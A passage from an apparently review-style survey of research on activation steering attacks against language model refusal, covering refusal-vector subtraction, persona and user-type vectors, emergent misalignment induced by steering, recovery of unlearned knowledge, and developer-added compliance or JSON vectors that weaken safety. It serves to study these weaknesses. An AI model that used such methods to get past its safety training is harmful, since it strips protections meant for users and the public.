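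The attack on harmful requests worked far better on Vicuna than on Llama 2, where steering reduced refusals only to 48%, compared with 16% for GCG. Wang and Shu also caution that an answer without a refusal may have little practical value. When they asked for code to send spam, the steered model answered, but the result was obviously poor. Their results show that one vector can change several trained behaviours. But they measured harmfulness by counting refusal phrases, so the AdvBench figures don't show how much real help an attacker would get.

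Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Safety Risks of Large Language Models through Concept Activation Vector*, dealt with the quality problem by pushing each activation only as far as necessary. They trained a simple classifier to estimate the probability that an activation h came from a harmful request:

P(harmful) = sigmoid(w·h + b)

The vector w and the number b are what the classifier learns, and the sigmoid function turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. All activations with the same probability lie on a flat surface at right angles to w. The shortest way to a lower probability is therefore straight along w, and the distance has an exact formula. If s is the value of w·h + b that corresponds to the target probability, the required coefficient is

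α = (s − b − w·h) / ‖w‖

where ‖w‖ is the length of w. A request that the classifier already considers harmless gets no push at all, while a blatantly harmful one gets a large push. A fixed coefficient would be too weak for some requests and strong enough to spoil the text for others.

In Llama 2 and Vicuna, the classifiers separated harmful from harmless requests with over 95% accuracy from about the tenth layer onwards, and over 98% near the last layer. Accuracy was much lower in Alpaca, a model without safety training (not the list of harmless instructions with the same name).

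Xu and colleagues attacked seven open-weight models with 50 requests from AdvBench and 50 from StrongREJECT. On the AdvBench requests, an average of 99.7% of replies contained no refusal phrase. GPT-4 judged 91.7% of replies relevant and 84.3% useful. Counting refusal phrases therefore overstates the attack's success by about 15 points compared with counting useful answers, though the stricter figure is still very high. On Llama 2 7B, only 2% of the replies had flaws such as repetition, compared with 44% for an attack that used the methods of Zou and colleagues' *Representation Engineering*.

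A classifier can pick up information that a model never uses, so its accuracy alone doesn't show that the direction w matters for refusal. Xu and colleagues therefore attacked single layers of Llama 2 7B. The attack raised the success rate at three deeper layers but not at the first layer, where the classifier couldn't separate the two kinds of request.

Xu and colleagues also found that the effect of a push at one layer tended to fade. Classifiers at the following layers rated the activation as more and more harmful, until it was roughly back where it would have been without the push. Pushing at several neighbouring layers prevented this recovery. The researchers suggest that layers represent safety in related but different ways. The finding fits with Arditi and colleagues' decision to remove their direction at every layer.

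### Steering the model's picture of its user

A model may also refuse or comply depending on who seems to be asking. In *Who's asking?*, Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) studied this in Llama 2 13B Chat. They wrote roughly 100 statements for each of several user types, such as selfish, altruistic, curious or law-abiding. They either placed these statements in the prompt or used them to build a steering vector with Panickssery and colleagues' method, which contrasts yes-or-no answers.

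For the test, another model reworded AdvBench requests to make them less blatant, because Llama 2 would have refused all the originals. Llama 2 responded to 39 of the 100 reworded requests without any intervention. The early version of the paper gives the response rate for each treatment.

| User type or behaviour | Statements in the prompt | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 27% | 23% | 53% |
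| Unlawful | 13% | 32% | 48% |
| Close-minded | 28% | 31% | 48% |
| Altruistic | 38% | 38% | 38% |
| Curious | 46% | 39% | 34% |
| Prefers coffee to tea | 42% | 45% | 40% |
| Refusing to answer | 25% | 32% | 42% |
| Agreeing to answer | 38% | 39% | 33% |

Subtracting the "selfish" vector worked best, raising the rate from 39% to 53%. Prompting was less effective. Only describing the user as curious raised the rate noticeably, and describing the user as altruistic made no difference. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suggest that the model treats claims of virtue as more suspect than admissions of vice.

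With 100 requests, chance alone could easily move a result by five percentage points. The result for coffee drinkers is another reason for caution, because a preference for coffee should have nothing to do with safety, yet adding their vector raised the rate to 45%, more than subtracting the refusal vector did. The results for selfish, unlawful and close-minded users are more convincing because they are larger and consistent with one another.

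Ghandeharioun and colleagues conclude that changing the apparent user works better than steering refusal directly. This holds for the refusal vector they built, but that vector was weak. It came from multiple-choice questions about whether the model saw fit to respond, and they applied it at one layer. Arditi and colleagues took theirs from real harmful and harmless requests and removed it at every layer, with a much larger effect. The comparison doesn't show that user types are a better target than a well-chosen refusal direction. The two targets may not even be very different, since the "selfish" vector had a cosine similarity of 0.88 with the refusal vector. (Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors after scaling both to length one, so 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.)

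To find out why the user vectors worked, the researchers copied steered activations into a new prompt that asked about the user's motives. With the "selfish" vector subtracted, the model described innocent motives, for example explaining a request for misinformation as a thought experiment to encourage critical thinking. When the model completed a sentence about the user's motives, "good" was also more likely relative to "bad" with the vector subtracted than with it added. These results support the idea that the vector changes how the model interprets the request, although a model's description of its own activations is indirect evidence.

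Their other experiment, early decoding, takes an activation from an earlier layer and sends it straight to the final step that chooses a token, skipping the later layers. If safety training acts in those later layers, skipping them might expose what the model would have written without it. In one test, human raters looked at output from the first five layers of Llama 2 13B and Vicuna 13B, on requests that both models normally refused. They found more harmful replies than usual, and more that were too garbled to be informative.

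In the final version of their paper, Ghandeharioun and colleagues report that early decoding from layers after layer 13 of a 40-layer model raised the response rate from 39% to 56%. The 56% figure counts a request as successful if decoding from any one of more than a dozen layers produced a response. The best single layer reached only 40%. They take this as a sign that different layers block different requests, but it could also result from making many attempts at each request.

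Early decoding also replaced only the first token of the reply, and the full model wrote the rest. The experiment shows that changing the first token can get an answer to a request the model otherwise refuses, so the model was capable of answering. It is weaker evidence that the early layers already contain harmful content that can be read out.

### From insecure code to other harmful requests

In the attacks described so far, the attacker chose a direction with an obvious connection to the behaviour. Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated areas. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning models to write insecure code. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) asked whether a steering vector could have the same effect without fine-tuning the model.

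They first fine-tuned a copy of the model on 6,000 programming requests with insecure answers. Then they ran the original and the fine-tuned copy on the same requests, without the answers, and averaged the difference:

v = average of (activation in the fine-tuned model − activation in the original)

Both models received identical text, so the difference reflects only what fine-tuning changed. Finally, this vector was multiplied by three and added to the original model at several layers while the model read the request and wrote the first few tokens of its reply.

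A reply counted as misaligned if GPT-4o-mini judged it both harmful and coherent. The table gives the share of misaligned replies to 313 requests from StrongREJECT. The last column gives the steered result on HEx-PHI, a set of 300 requests in ten categories.

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned | Steered | Steered, HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.0% | 11.5% | 18.2% | 27.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.3% | 13.4% | 19.8% | 39.7% |
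| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.0% | 19.8% | 23.3% | 35.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 1.6% | 21.7% | 57.5% | 62.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.9% | 1.9% | 11.2% | 15.3% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 2.2% | 0.6% | 20.5% | 34.0% |

In Qwen3.5-27B the rate rose in all 16 categories of the two test sets, including disinformation, illegal goods, malware, economic harm and political campaigning. Malware is close to insecure code, but most of the other subjects have little to do with programming. Vectors from fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips also raised the rate. The steered models' harmful replies contained less stray programming talk than the fine-tuned models' harmful replies.

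Steering beat fine-tuning in every model, but the comparison isn't entirely fair. Cao and colleagues tripled the vector, which moved the steered model further in the direction of fine-tuning than fine-tuning did. This probably helps explain why steering raised Llama 3.1-8B's StrongREJECT rate to 20.5% while fine-tuning lowered it. The figures are also imprecise, since two of the paper's tables give 23.3% and 33.6% for what appears to be the same steering of Qwen3.5-27B. That difference is larger than steering's advantage over fine-tuning on that model.

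The effect depended heavily on the strength of the push. In a separate series on the same model, misaligned replies rose from 0.3% at the weakest setting to 37.4% at a middle one, then fell to zero at the strongest. That drop was not a return to safe behavior, because only four of the 313 replies at the strongest setting were coherent enough to count.

As a control, Cao and colleagues tested a vector from fine-tuning on secure code, and it produced no misaligned replies on either test set. Nearly all of the replies were coherent, so garbled output doesn't explain the result. This is good evidence that the effect depends on what the fine-tuning taught. However, they didn't scale the two vectors to the same length, so the secure-code vector may have had less effect partly because it was shorter. Oddly, the model fine-tuned on secure code itself gave misaligned replies to 9.9% of the StrongREJECT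 requests.

The results of Cao and colleagues show that a vector from a narrow task can break refusal across many subjects, but not that the model acquired bad aims or gives harmful advice unprompted. StrongREJECT and HEx-PHI consist of direct harmful requests, so a model whose only fault was a missing refusal would score badly on both. Betley and colleagues distinguished emergent misalignment from a jailbreak because their models could still refuse such requests while giving disturbing answers to open-ended questions. Dunefsky and Cohan (2025), whose work Cao and colleagues cite, provide better evidence for this wider effect. They found that vectors that made a model write vulnerable code also produced harmful answers to unrelated open-ended questions.

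The Qwen3.5 models are recent and can reason before they answer, but Cao and colleagues turned reasoning off in the experiments on the 27-billion-parameter version. Their results therefore extend the evidence on steering attacks to newer models, though not to newer models while they are reasoning.

### Character traits

Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) took a more general approach in *Persona Vectors*, with traits such as malice, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method starts from only a plain-language description of the trait. An automated process uses the description to obtain replies with and without the trait. The persona vector is the usual difference between the model's average activations for the two sets of replies.

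Developers can subtract the vector to suppress a trait, such as an unwanted one that fine-tuning produced. They can also monitor the trait by measuring how far a model's activations extend along the vector. Later researchers combined such vectors to control several traits at once. They built ten, one for each end of the five scales in the Big Five, a standard model of human personality.

Adding a trait's vector instead of subtracting it makes the trait stronger, and an attacker only needs to be able to describe the trait. This makes traits other than refusal possible targets. A sycophantic or dishonest assistant could do damage while answering harmless questions, and a test that counts refusals wouldn't detect it. If a judge rates replies as more malicious when a vector is added, this shows that the vector influences malice as the judge understands it, but not that the unsteered model has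 a hidden malicious character, since a model trained on a lot of fiction can produce a villain's lines on demand.

### Information that developers tried to remove

Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the model, so some developers try to remove that knowledge, which is called unlearning. They usually train the model further until it stops answering questions about the chosen subject, while trying to preserve everything else. Steering is one way to check whether the knowledge is gone or only harder to reach.

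*Extracting Unlearned Information from LLMs with Activation Steering* (2024) had the most success with broad subjects. In one test, steering recovered much of what a model had supposedly unlearned about the Harry Potter books. It worked less well when the unlearning had removed narrower pieces of information. The paper attributes this difference to the many connections between the characters, places and events of Harry Potter, which steering can use to recover seemingly forgotten information, while an isolated fact has fewer such connections.

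Xu and colleagues found something similar for harmful requests. They tested a Llama 2 7B model that other researchers had treated with Eraser, a method for unlearning harmful knowledge. Three prompt attacks had success rates of only 0.5% to 8.3% on AdvBench requests. Steering produced replies without a refusal phrase 97.3% of the time, and their average harmfulness was 4.72 out of 5.

A steering vector is a list of a few thousand numbers, far too short to contain the plots of seven novels or instructions for hundreds of crimes. When a steered model gives correct details that it couldn't give before, those details almost certainly come from its weights, which means the unlearning was incomplete. Failing to recover a fact by steering doesn't prove that the fact is gone, because the researchers may have picked the wrong direction.

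The Eraser result also needs careful interpretation, because a harmfulness score doesn't measure whether instructions are correct. A model that had lost the relevant knowledge could still score highly by making up instructions. The Harry Potter result is easier to verify, since anyone can check the answers against the books.

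## Can steering for a harmless purpose weaken refusal?

Most people who steer a model aren't trying to get around its safety training. Xiong and colleagues tested vectors that a developer might add to a product, and Korznikov and colleagues tested random directions and sparse autoencoder features. Both studies found that steering raised the share of harmful requests that models answered, with increases ranging from about one percentage point to more than 36.

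### Steering towards compliance or JSON

Xiong and colleagues steered three open-weight chat models: Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B. The compliance vector is the main direction along which activations differed between the paired refusing and complying replies mentioned earlier. For the JSON vector, they ran 400 requests with and without an instruction to answer in JSON and averaged the difference in activations. They used no harmful requests to build either vector.

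Both vectors worked as intended. With compliance steering, Gemma refused 1 of 100 harmless requests instead of 18. The other two models had less room to improve. Refusals fell from 9 to 6 in Llama 2 and from 2 to 0 in Llama 3, and either change could be due to chance. JSON steering raised the share of valid JSON from 61% to 74% in Llama 2, from 63% to 69% in Llama 3 and from 69% to 81% in Gemma.

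The researchers then sent each model 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, first as written and then using Composition-of-Principles (CoP), an automated prompt attack that combines persuasion tactics and keeps rewriting a request in response to the model's replies. The table gives attack success rates as measured by HarmBench's classifier.

| Model | No steering | Compliance | JSON | CoP, no steering | CoP + compliance | CoP + JSON |
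|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 16% | 11.5% | 77% | 94.25% | 88.75% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2% | 38.5% | 20% | 71% | 81.25% | 79.5% |
| Gemma 7B | 3.25% | 25.5% | 15.5% | 71% | 93.5% | 90.25% |

The increases on plain requests are much too large to be chance. In Llama 3, compliance steering raised the number of harmful answers from 8 to 154 out of 400. It reduced refusals of harmless requests by only two per hundred, which is far too small a benefit to justify that increase.

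The compliance result isn't very surprising, because the vector is a refusal vector with its sign reversed and nothing in the harmless data could have limited its effect to harmless requests. The JSON result is more interesting because an output format has no obvious connection with safety. However, Xiong and colleagues report no comparison with random vectors of the same length, so we can't tell from their results whether the effect is specific to JSON steering or whether any vector of that length would have done the same.

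The JSON effect was also smaller on SorryBench, another set of harmful requests. JSON steering lowered refusal rates by 2 to 15 percentage points when measured with one classifier, and by only 3 to 5 with another. The two classifiers gave different results even for Llama 3 without steering, with a refusal rate of 25% under the first and 86% under the second. Compliance steering lowered refusals in all three models under both classifiers.

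### Steering combined with prompt attacks

Xiong and colleagues call steering a "force multiplier" for prompt attacks. One way to check this is to compare the measured success rate with the rate expected if steering and CoP worked independently. Compliance steering leaves Llama 2 safe on 84% of plain requests, and CoP leaves the unsteered model safe on 23%. Independent effects would therefore leave the model safe on 0.84 × 0.23, or about 19% of requests, for a success rate of 81%. The measured rate was 94.25%. For Gemma, the same calculation gives 78%, and the measured rate was 93.5%.

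In those two models, the combination did more damage than the separate effects would suggest. For Llama 3, the sum is 82% and the measured rate was 81.25%, which shows no multiplying effect. But another table in the paper gives 93% for what appears to be the same Llama 3 test, so this exception may not be real. The paper's introduction also mentions success rates of nearly 99%, although the highest rate in any of its tables is 94.25%.

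The researchers ran smaller tests on Llama 2 with 50 requests and two other attacks that rewrite requests automatically, PAIR and TAP. Compliance steering raised PAIR's success rate from 10% to 20% and TAP's from 20% to 34%. JSON steering raised the same baselines to 14% and 26%, a gain of only two requests for PAIR and three for TAP.

Xiong and colleagues also tried compliance steering on a newer model, GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI released with open weights in 2025. Without a prompt attack, the success rate rose from 0% to 6%, or three requests out of 50. With CoP, it rose from 62% to 84%. In a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, they extended the study to steering for truthfulness and for better reasoning, and report that these vectors also weaken safety.

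### A more careful developer

A developer who knew about this risk could build the vector and set its strength to preserve refusal of harmful requests. Goyal and Daumé (2026) tested whether that is enough in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* They steered four Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, to refuse fewer requests that only sound harmful, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. Their training examples included harmful requests paired with refusals, and they chose the strength that produced the largest gap between compliance with harmless and harmful requests.

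These precautions mostly worked on plain harmful requests. The table shows the results for the simplest of the five methods, a difference of averages. A response counts as safe if Llama Guard 2 does not classify it as harmful. For the last column, the researchers put each of 25 known jailbreak prompts in front of each of 100 harmful requests, for 2,500 tests per model.

| Model | Answers to harmless but alarming requests | Safe responses to plain harmful requests | Safe responses with jailbreak prompts |
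|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 84% → 92% | 97% → 93% | 55% → 27% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84% → 94% | 88% → 86% | 60% → 44% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 68% → 100% | 95% → 87% | 92% → 77% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63% → 81% | 92% → 96% | 60% → 44% |

All five methods made all four models more vulnerable to the jailbreak prompts, although a few of the increases were small. A developer who tested only plain requests would have concluded that the steering was safe or nearly safe.

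Xiong and colleagues tuned the compliance vector's strength on Llama 3 for good answers to ordinary questions and a low refusal rate, which they measured on harmful questions from SorryBench. No safety-conscious developer would tune a product to refuse fewer harmful questions, so their figure of 38.5% may be close to a worst case for plain requests. They also avoided most of the increase by including harmful requests and refusals in the vector's data. The extra weakness against prompt attacks seems harder to avoid, since Goyal and Daumé found it despite taking precautions.

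### Why the first few tokens matter

To explain how a vector for JSON output can lead a model to answer a harmful request, Xiong and colleagues start from an observation about safety training. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that this training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply. For example, the chat version of Llama 2 7B began 96.1% of its replies to one set of harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

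Much of a model's refusal depends on those openings. Qi and colleagues found that the base version of Llama 2 7B, which has had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When they started its replies with a short refusal phrase, the rate fell to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase. The base model had learned from ordinary text that a sentence beginning with an apology rarely continues with instructions.

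Xiong and colleagues therefore split the probability of a whole reply y to a request x into two factors:

P(y | x) = P(first k tokens | x) × P(remaining tokens | x, first k tokens)

The first factor covers the opening, where the model either refuses or begins to answer, and the second covers the rest of the response. If safety training mostly changed the first factor, steering only has to disturb the opening to weaken refusal. A vector that makes "Sure" or an opening JSON bracket more likely also makes "I cannot" less likely, and the model then continues the answer it has started.

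To see where steering changes a model's predictions, Xiong and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For distributions p and q over the next token t, it is

D(p‖q) = Σ p(t) log[p(t)/q(t)]

and it is zero when the two are identical. As an invented example, suppose the original model starts a reply with "I" 90% of the time and "Sure" 10% of the time, while the steered model does so 40% and 60% of the time. The divergence is 0.55, using natural logarithms. If the split at a later token is 95 to 5 in the original model and 94 to 6 in the steered one, the divergence is only about 0.001.

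The researchers took Mistral 7B's harmful answers to 125 HarmBench requests and fed them token by token to the original and steered versions of Llama 3 and Gemma. They compared the two versions' predictions at each position. With both vectors, the predictions diverged most at the first few tokens, especially on harmful requests, and the divergence then quickly levelled off. Qi and colleagues had found a similar early peak when they compared safety-trained models with their base versions.

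The early peak fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. KL divergence measures how much the predictions changed, but not whether they moved from refusing to answering. Both versions were also given the same harmful answer to continue. By the tenth token, that answer had already started to comply, so there was little room for their predictions to differ.

Two experiments from the previous section provide more direct evidence. Ghandeharioun and colleagues replaced only the first token of each reply and got answers to some requests that the model otherwise refused. Cao and colleagues steered the model only while it read the request and wrote its first few tokens, and it still produced harmful replies.

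### Why later tokens follow

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, examined the second half of the explanation. For 256 harmful requests, each with a written refusal and a written harmful answer, they measured the probability two base models assigned to each successive token. The probability rose sharply after the first few positions and then stayed high for both refusals and harmful answers, so a base model readily continues either kind of reply once the reply has begun.

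The same tendency could explain why safety training changes the later tokens so little. Training adjusts the weights in proportion to gradients, and a model that already predicts the right token with near certainty produces almost no gradient. Lyu and colleagues show that if the next token's probability is above 1 − ε, the gradient of the model's predictions is smaller than C√(2ε), where C is a constant. The later words of a refusal are easy to predict from its opening, so training on them changes the weights very little.

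However, the measured later probabilities were around 0.5, where the bound is not very informative. Lyu and colleagues reasonably point out that 0.5 is high for open-ended text, which can be worded in many ways, and they present the result as support for a weaker version of their assumption.

A reply can also turn harmful long after a proper refusal has begun, as Lyu and colleagues found. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) describes a model trained to reason about safety whose divergence from the base model stays high throughout the answer, not just in the opening. This seems to be the exception, since *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes the safety training of current models as shallow. Xiong and colleagues' KL measurements cover only Llama 3 and Gemma, so it is unclear how well the explanation applies to a model that reasons at length before it answers.

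### Do harmful requests start to look harmless?

Xiong and colleagues also propose that steering changes how the model represents the request. They found that a linear classifier could use Llama 3's activations at any layer to separate harmful from harmless requests with high accuracy. As with the refusal score in the worked example, a steering vector that points even slightly towards the harmless side shifts every harmful request in that direction.

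Their evidence for this is a set of plots made with t-SNE, a method that reduces thousands of dimensions to two while trying to keep neighbouring points together. They plotted activations from layer 30 and drew a straight line between the harmful and harmless requests. With compliance steering, 60.8% of the harmful requests crossed to the harmless side, and with JSON steering 58.2% did.

These percentages deserve little weight. t-SNE distorts the activation space to fit it onto a page, so a straight line on the plot doesn't correspond to any flat boundary in the model, and distances across the plot have no fixed meaning. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that the line is only illustrative. The percentages also don't track behaviour very well. JSON steering moved about as many requests across the line as compliance steering did, but led Llama 3 to give roughly half as many harmful answers.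 Layer 30 is also close to the end of a 32-layer model, so an activation there may reflect the reply the model is about to give as much as its reading of the request. Applying the original classifier directly to the steered activations would have been simpler.

Goyal and Daumé offer a related explanation for the loss of resistance to jailbreaks. In Qwen2.5-7B, putting a jailbreak prompt in front of harmful requests moved their activations closer to those of harmless requests. This evidence also comes from a two-dimensional plot, although it is a linear projection, which distorts less. The toy model from the first section, which refuses whenever the refusal score is above 4, shows how this would work. Suppose a vector meant to reduce needless refusals lowers every score by 1. The model still refuses a plain harmful request whose score falls from 5.6 to 4.6, but it complies with one with a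 jailbreak prompt whose score falls from 4.5 to 3.5.

### Random directions and harmless features

Compliance and JSON vectors push the model towards a particular kind of opening. Korznikov and colleagues asked whether the direction needs any meaning. They added random directions to models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Falcon 3 and Falcon H1 families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They also steered Llama 3.1-8B with 1,000 sparse autoencoder features, and tested both kinds of direction on JailbreakBench's 100 harmful requests.

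Steering in random directions made models from every family tested comply with harmful requests, though not often. In the first version of their paper, from September 2025, Korznikov and colleagues reported average rates of harmful compliance between 2% and 27%. In the version for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICLR, they reported a range of 1% to 13%. Steering at early and middle layers weakened refusal much more than steering near the final layers.

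The unsteered models complied with none of the 100 requests, but the lowest steered rates are still hard to distinguish from normal behaviour, because a model that complies with 1% of harmful requests has a 37% chance of complying with none in a list of 100. The average of 4.6% for Llama 3.1-8B in the revised paper is harder to explain this way.

Steering with harmless features weakened refusal about as much as steering in random directions. In the first version of the paper, features had a 2 to 4 percentage point larger effect, but that comparison used a single harmful request. In the conference version, the researchers call the two comparable. In the February 2026 revision, 353 of the 1,000 features each made the model comply with at least five harmful requests, compared with 387 of 1,000 random directions on the same model. (One figure caption still gives the first version's count of 668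 features.)

Those counts are less alarming than they sound and add little to the average. If every direction had a 4.6% chance of breaking each of 100 requests, about half of all directions would break five or more. The most damaging feature is more informative because it broke 35 requests, which would almost never happen by chance alone.

The dangerous features could not be identified by their labels. In the first version, the worst features had labels such as "brand identity" and "physical positioning". The most damaging ones also had almost no overlap with the refusal direction.

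A feature's effect on one request also didn't reliably predict its effect on others. Korznikov and colleagues calculated how likely a feature that made the model comply with a harmful request in one category was to do the same for a random request in another. The probability was often barely higher than the second category's average. Features that worked on the most resistant categories were slightly more likely to work on the easier ones, but the researchers found no other pattern. An operator therefore can't rely on testing features on a few requests and banning the ones that fail, because a feature that passes may still make the model comply with some other harmful request.

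For at least 94 of the 100 requests, some random steering direction made Llama 3.1-8B give a harmful answer, even though most directions failed on any given request. This figure comes from a check of the automated judge. The researchers took one reply per request that the judge had labelled harmful, and human reviewers agreed with 94 of the 100 labels.

Combining random directions into one made them far more effective on requests that had not been used to choose the directions. In the first version of the paper, harmful compliance rose about fourfold on average, and in Falcon 3 7B it rose from 5.7% to 63.4%. The effect varied widely between models, and in Qwen2.5-32B the combined direction was less effective than random ones. Where combining worked, the individual directions presumably shared something too weak to notice in any one of them.

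The "brand identity" feature that got past the safeguards on Goodfire's Ember service is not a typical case, because it had led the model to answer an unusually large number of harmful requests in these tests. Korznikov and colleagues give three more harmful answers from the service in an appendix.

### How strong was the steering?

Weakened refusal would be less worrying if it occurred only when steering was strong enough to wreck the model. Korznikov and colleagues set the strength as a multiple of the average activation's length, from 0.75 to 2 in the first version of their paper. Their revised tests on Llama 3.1-8B used 0.75. A random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions is almost always nearly at right angles to the activation, so steering at 0.75 produces an activation with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the original. At 2, the similarity falls to about 0.45, and most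 of what the next layer receives is noise.

These are large disturbances. Harmful compliance rose with steering strength up to a point and then fell, because the output stopped making sense and the judge counted incoherent replies as safe. The strength at which compliance peaked also differed between models. Few developers would add so much noise to a product on purpose, so the random-direction results are better evidence of how fragile refusal is than of how a typical steered product behaves.

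The developer vectors are harder to dismiss on these grounds. Xiong and colleagues chose a strength of about 1.3 because Llama 3 then answered ordinary questions about as well as it did without steering. Their scale isn't comparable with Korznikov and colleagues' multiples. In a comparison of answer quality that used GPT-4, all three of their models scored at least slightly higher with compliance steering. Goyal and Daumé found that scores on the MMLU and GSM8K ability tests mostly stayed within the margin of error. The exception was one method that badly damaged Qwen. A model can therefore become much easier to misuse while performing about as well as before on the quality and ability tests its developer is likely to run.

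### Does a rate of a few per cent matter?

Suppose a service receives a million requests a day and one in a thousand is harmful. The service would give 46 harmful answers a day at a failure rate of 4.6%, and 385 at the 38.5% that Xiong and colleagues measured for Llama 3.

The 4.6% is an average over many directions, but a developer normally uses only one. With that direction, the model might comply with none of the harmful requests, or with 35 in 100. If the software always picks the most probable token, as in Korznikov and colleagues' tests, the same request gets the same reply every time, so anyone who finds a request that gets past refusal can reuse it.

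The developer can find out which kind of vector it has only by testing it on enough harmful requests. If the true failure rate is 4.6%, a test with 20 requests has a 39% chance of finding no failures. With 100 requests, the chance falls below 1%.

For almost every request in JailbreakBench, at least one random direction got the model to comply, so a low average success rate gives much less protection on a service where customers can try one feature after another.

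A few percentage points hardly matter for a determined attacker who can only send prompts, since CoP already succeeded on 71% to 77% of requests without steering. They matter more for people who would ask a harmful question once, in plain words, and give up if the model refused. They also matter more for some requests than others, but an average rate counts every failure equally, and JailbreakBench includes requests for both fake product reviews and help with mass violence.

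## Is the damage explained by overlap with the refusal direction?

The toy model in the first section suggests a simple reason why harmless steering might weaken refusal. If r is the refusal direction and v is a steering vector, adding αv changes an activation's refusal component by

α(r·v) = α‖v‖ cos(v, r)

where ‖v‖ is the length of v and cos(v, r) is the cosine similarity. According to this overlap hypothesis, a vector weakens refusal to the extent that it points against r. A vector pointing along r strengthens refusal, and one at right angles to r does nothing. If that were the whole story, a developer could check any vector with a dot product and repair a bad one by projecting r out.

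The main study of this hypothesis found that overlap with the refusal direction predicts the damage very well, but that removing the overlap repairs only a small part of the damage.

### Nine behaviour vectors in six models

In a study published in the Findings of the ACL, a language-processing conference, in July 2026, Li and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 3 to 32 billion parameters. For each model they used Panickssery and colleagues' multiple-choice method to build nine steering vectors. They built these to steer behaviours including sycophancy, openness, survival instinct, self-awareness, coordination with other AIs and opposition to LGBTQ rights.

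They added each vector with coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5 and tested the models on JailbreakBench's 100 harmful requests. They sent the requests as written and inside two simple prompt attacks. Prefix injection tells the model to start its answer by agreeing to the request, and refusal suppression forbids the usual wording of a refusal.

Steering typically changed the attack success rate by less than 15 percentage points on plain requests. With the prompt attacks, the change was often more than 30 points, and the largest changes were a 57-point rise and a 50-point fall. The name of the steered behaviour poorly predicted the effect. Sycophancy and openness generally made the models easier to attack, as one might expect, but the vector for coordinating with other AIs made them harder to attack.

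The vectors' cosines with the refusal direction r explained this better. The sycophancy and self-awareness vectors pointed against r, while the vectors for coordinating with other AIs and opposing LGBTQ rights pointed along it. Li and colleagues conclude that the cause is geometric rather than semantic, but it could be both. Models learn to refuse text like hostile statements about a minority, so the vector for opposing LGBTQ rights may overlap with r because of its meaning.

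To put a number on each vector's effect, they took the difference between the two ends of the range:

effect = [success rate at α = 1.5 − success rate at α = −1.5] / 3

For each model, they fitted a straight line that predicts this effect from the cosine. R² is the share of the variation in the effect across vectors that the line accounts for.

| Model | Steepness of the line, prefix injection | R², plain requests | R², prefix injection | R², refusal suppression |
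|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.5 | 0.66 | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| Llama 2 7B | −36.5 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Gemma 7B | −82.1 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −125.2 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | −180.7 | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −193.4 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.91 |

Under prefix injection, overlap with the refusal direction predicts the effect with an R² of at least 0.85 in five models, but the R² is almost zero in the smallest. In the other two conditions, overlap predicts the effect fairly well in the smallest model too. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the effects of two vectors whose cosines with the refusal direction differ by 0.1 would differ by about 19 percentage points for each unit of the coefficient.

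Refusals of harmless requests changed in the same way. In the Qwen models, the self-awareness vector reduced them and the anti-LGBTQ vector sharply increased them. This fits the hypothesis, because a shift along r should affect every request, not only harmful ones.

Li and colleagues also conclude that larger models are more sensitive to overlap. Among the Qwen models, the slope gets steeper with size under both attacks, but on plain requests the slopes are −22, −27, −20 and −29, with no clear trend. Cosine also ignores vector length, so if the vectors are longer in larger models, the slope would be steeper even if those models were no more sensitive.

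### How much can nine vectors show?

Each line is fitted to nine points. In Llama 2 and Gemma under prefix injection, the correlation is −0.93 and the usual 95% interval is about −0.70 to −0.98, so the true R² could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.97. For the smallest Qwen model, the interval is −0.57 to 0.74, which rules out a relationship as strong as in the other models but not a moderate one.

The six models aren't six independent tests, because Li and colleagues used the same nine behaviours in all of them and four of the models come from one family. The cosines also fall into two groups, one on each side of zero. A straight line can fit two groups well even if cosine and damage are unrelated within each group.

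The measure of effect has a more serious limitation. A vector that weakened refusal equally whether it was added or subtracted would score zero, even though it would be a clear counterexample to the overlap hypothesis. However, Li and colleagues found that reversing a vector roughly reversed its effect.

Li and Kasneci, two of the same researchers, later reported an apparent exception in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (2026). They tested Llama 3.1-8B with three behaviour vectors and several prompt attacks. Under AutoDAN, an automated attack, steering raised the average success rate by 29.9 points at a coefficient of 1.5 and by 23.6 points at −1.5. But these averages pool the three vectors, and the unsteered model almost never gave a harmful answer, so the success rate had almost no room to fall. The averages would look much the same if one vector did damage only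 when added and another only when subtracted.

### Removing the overlap

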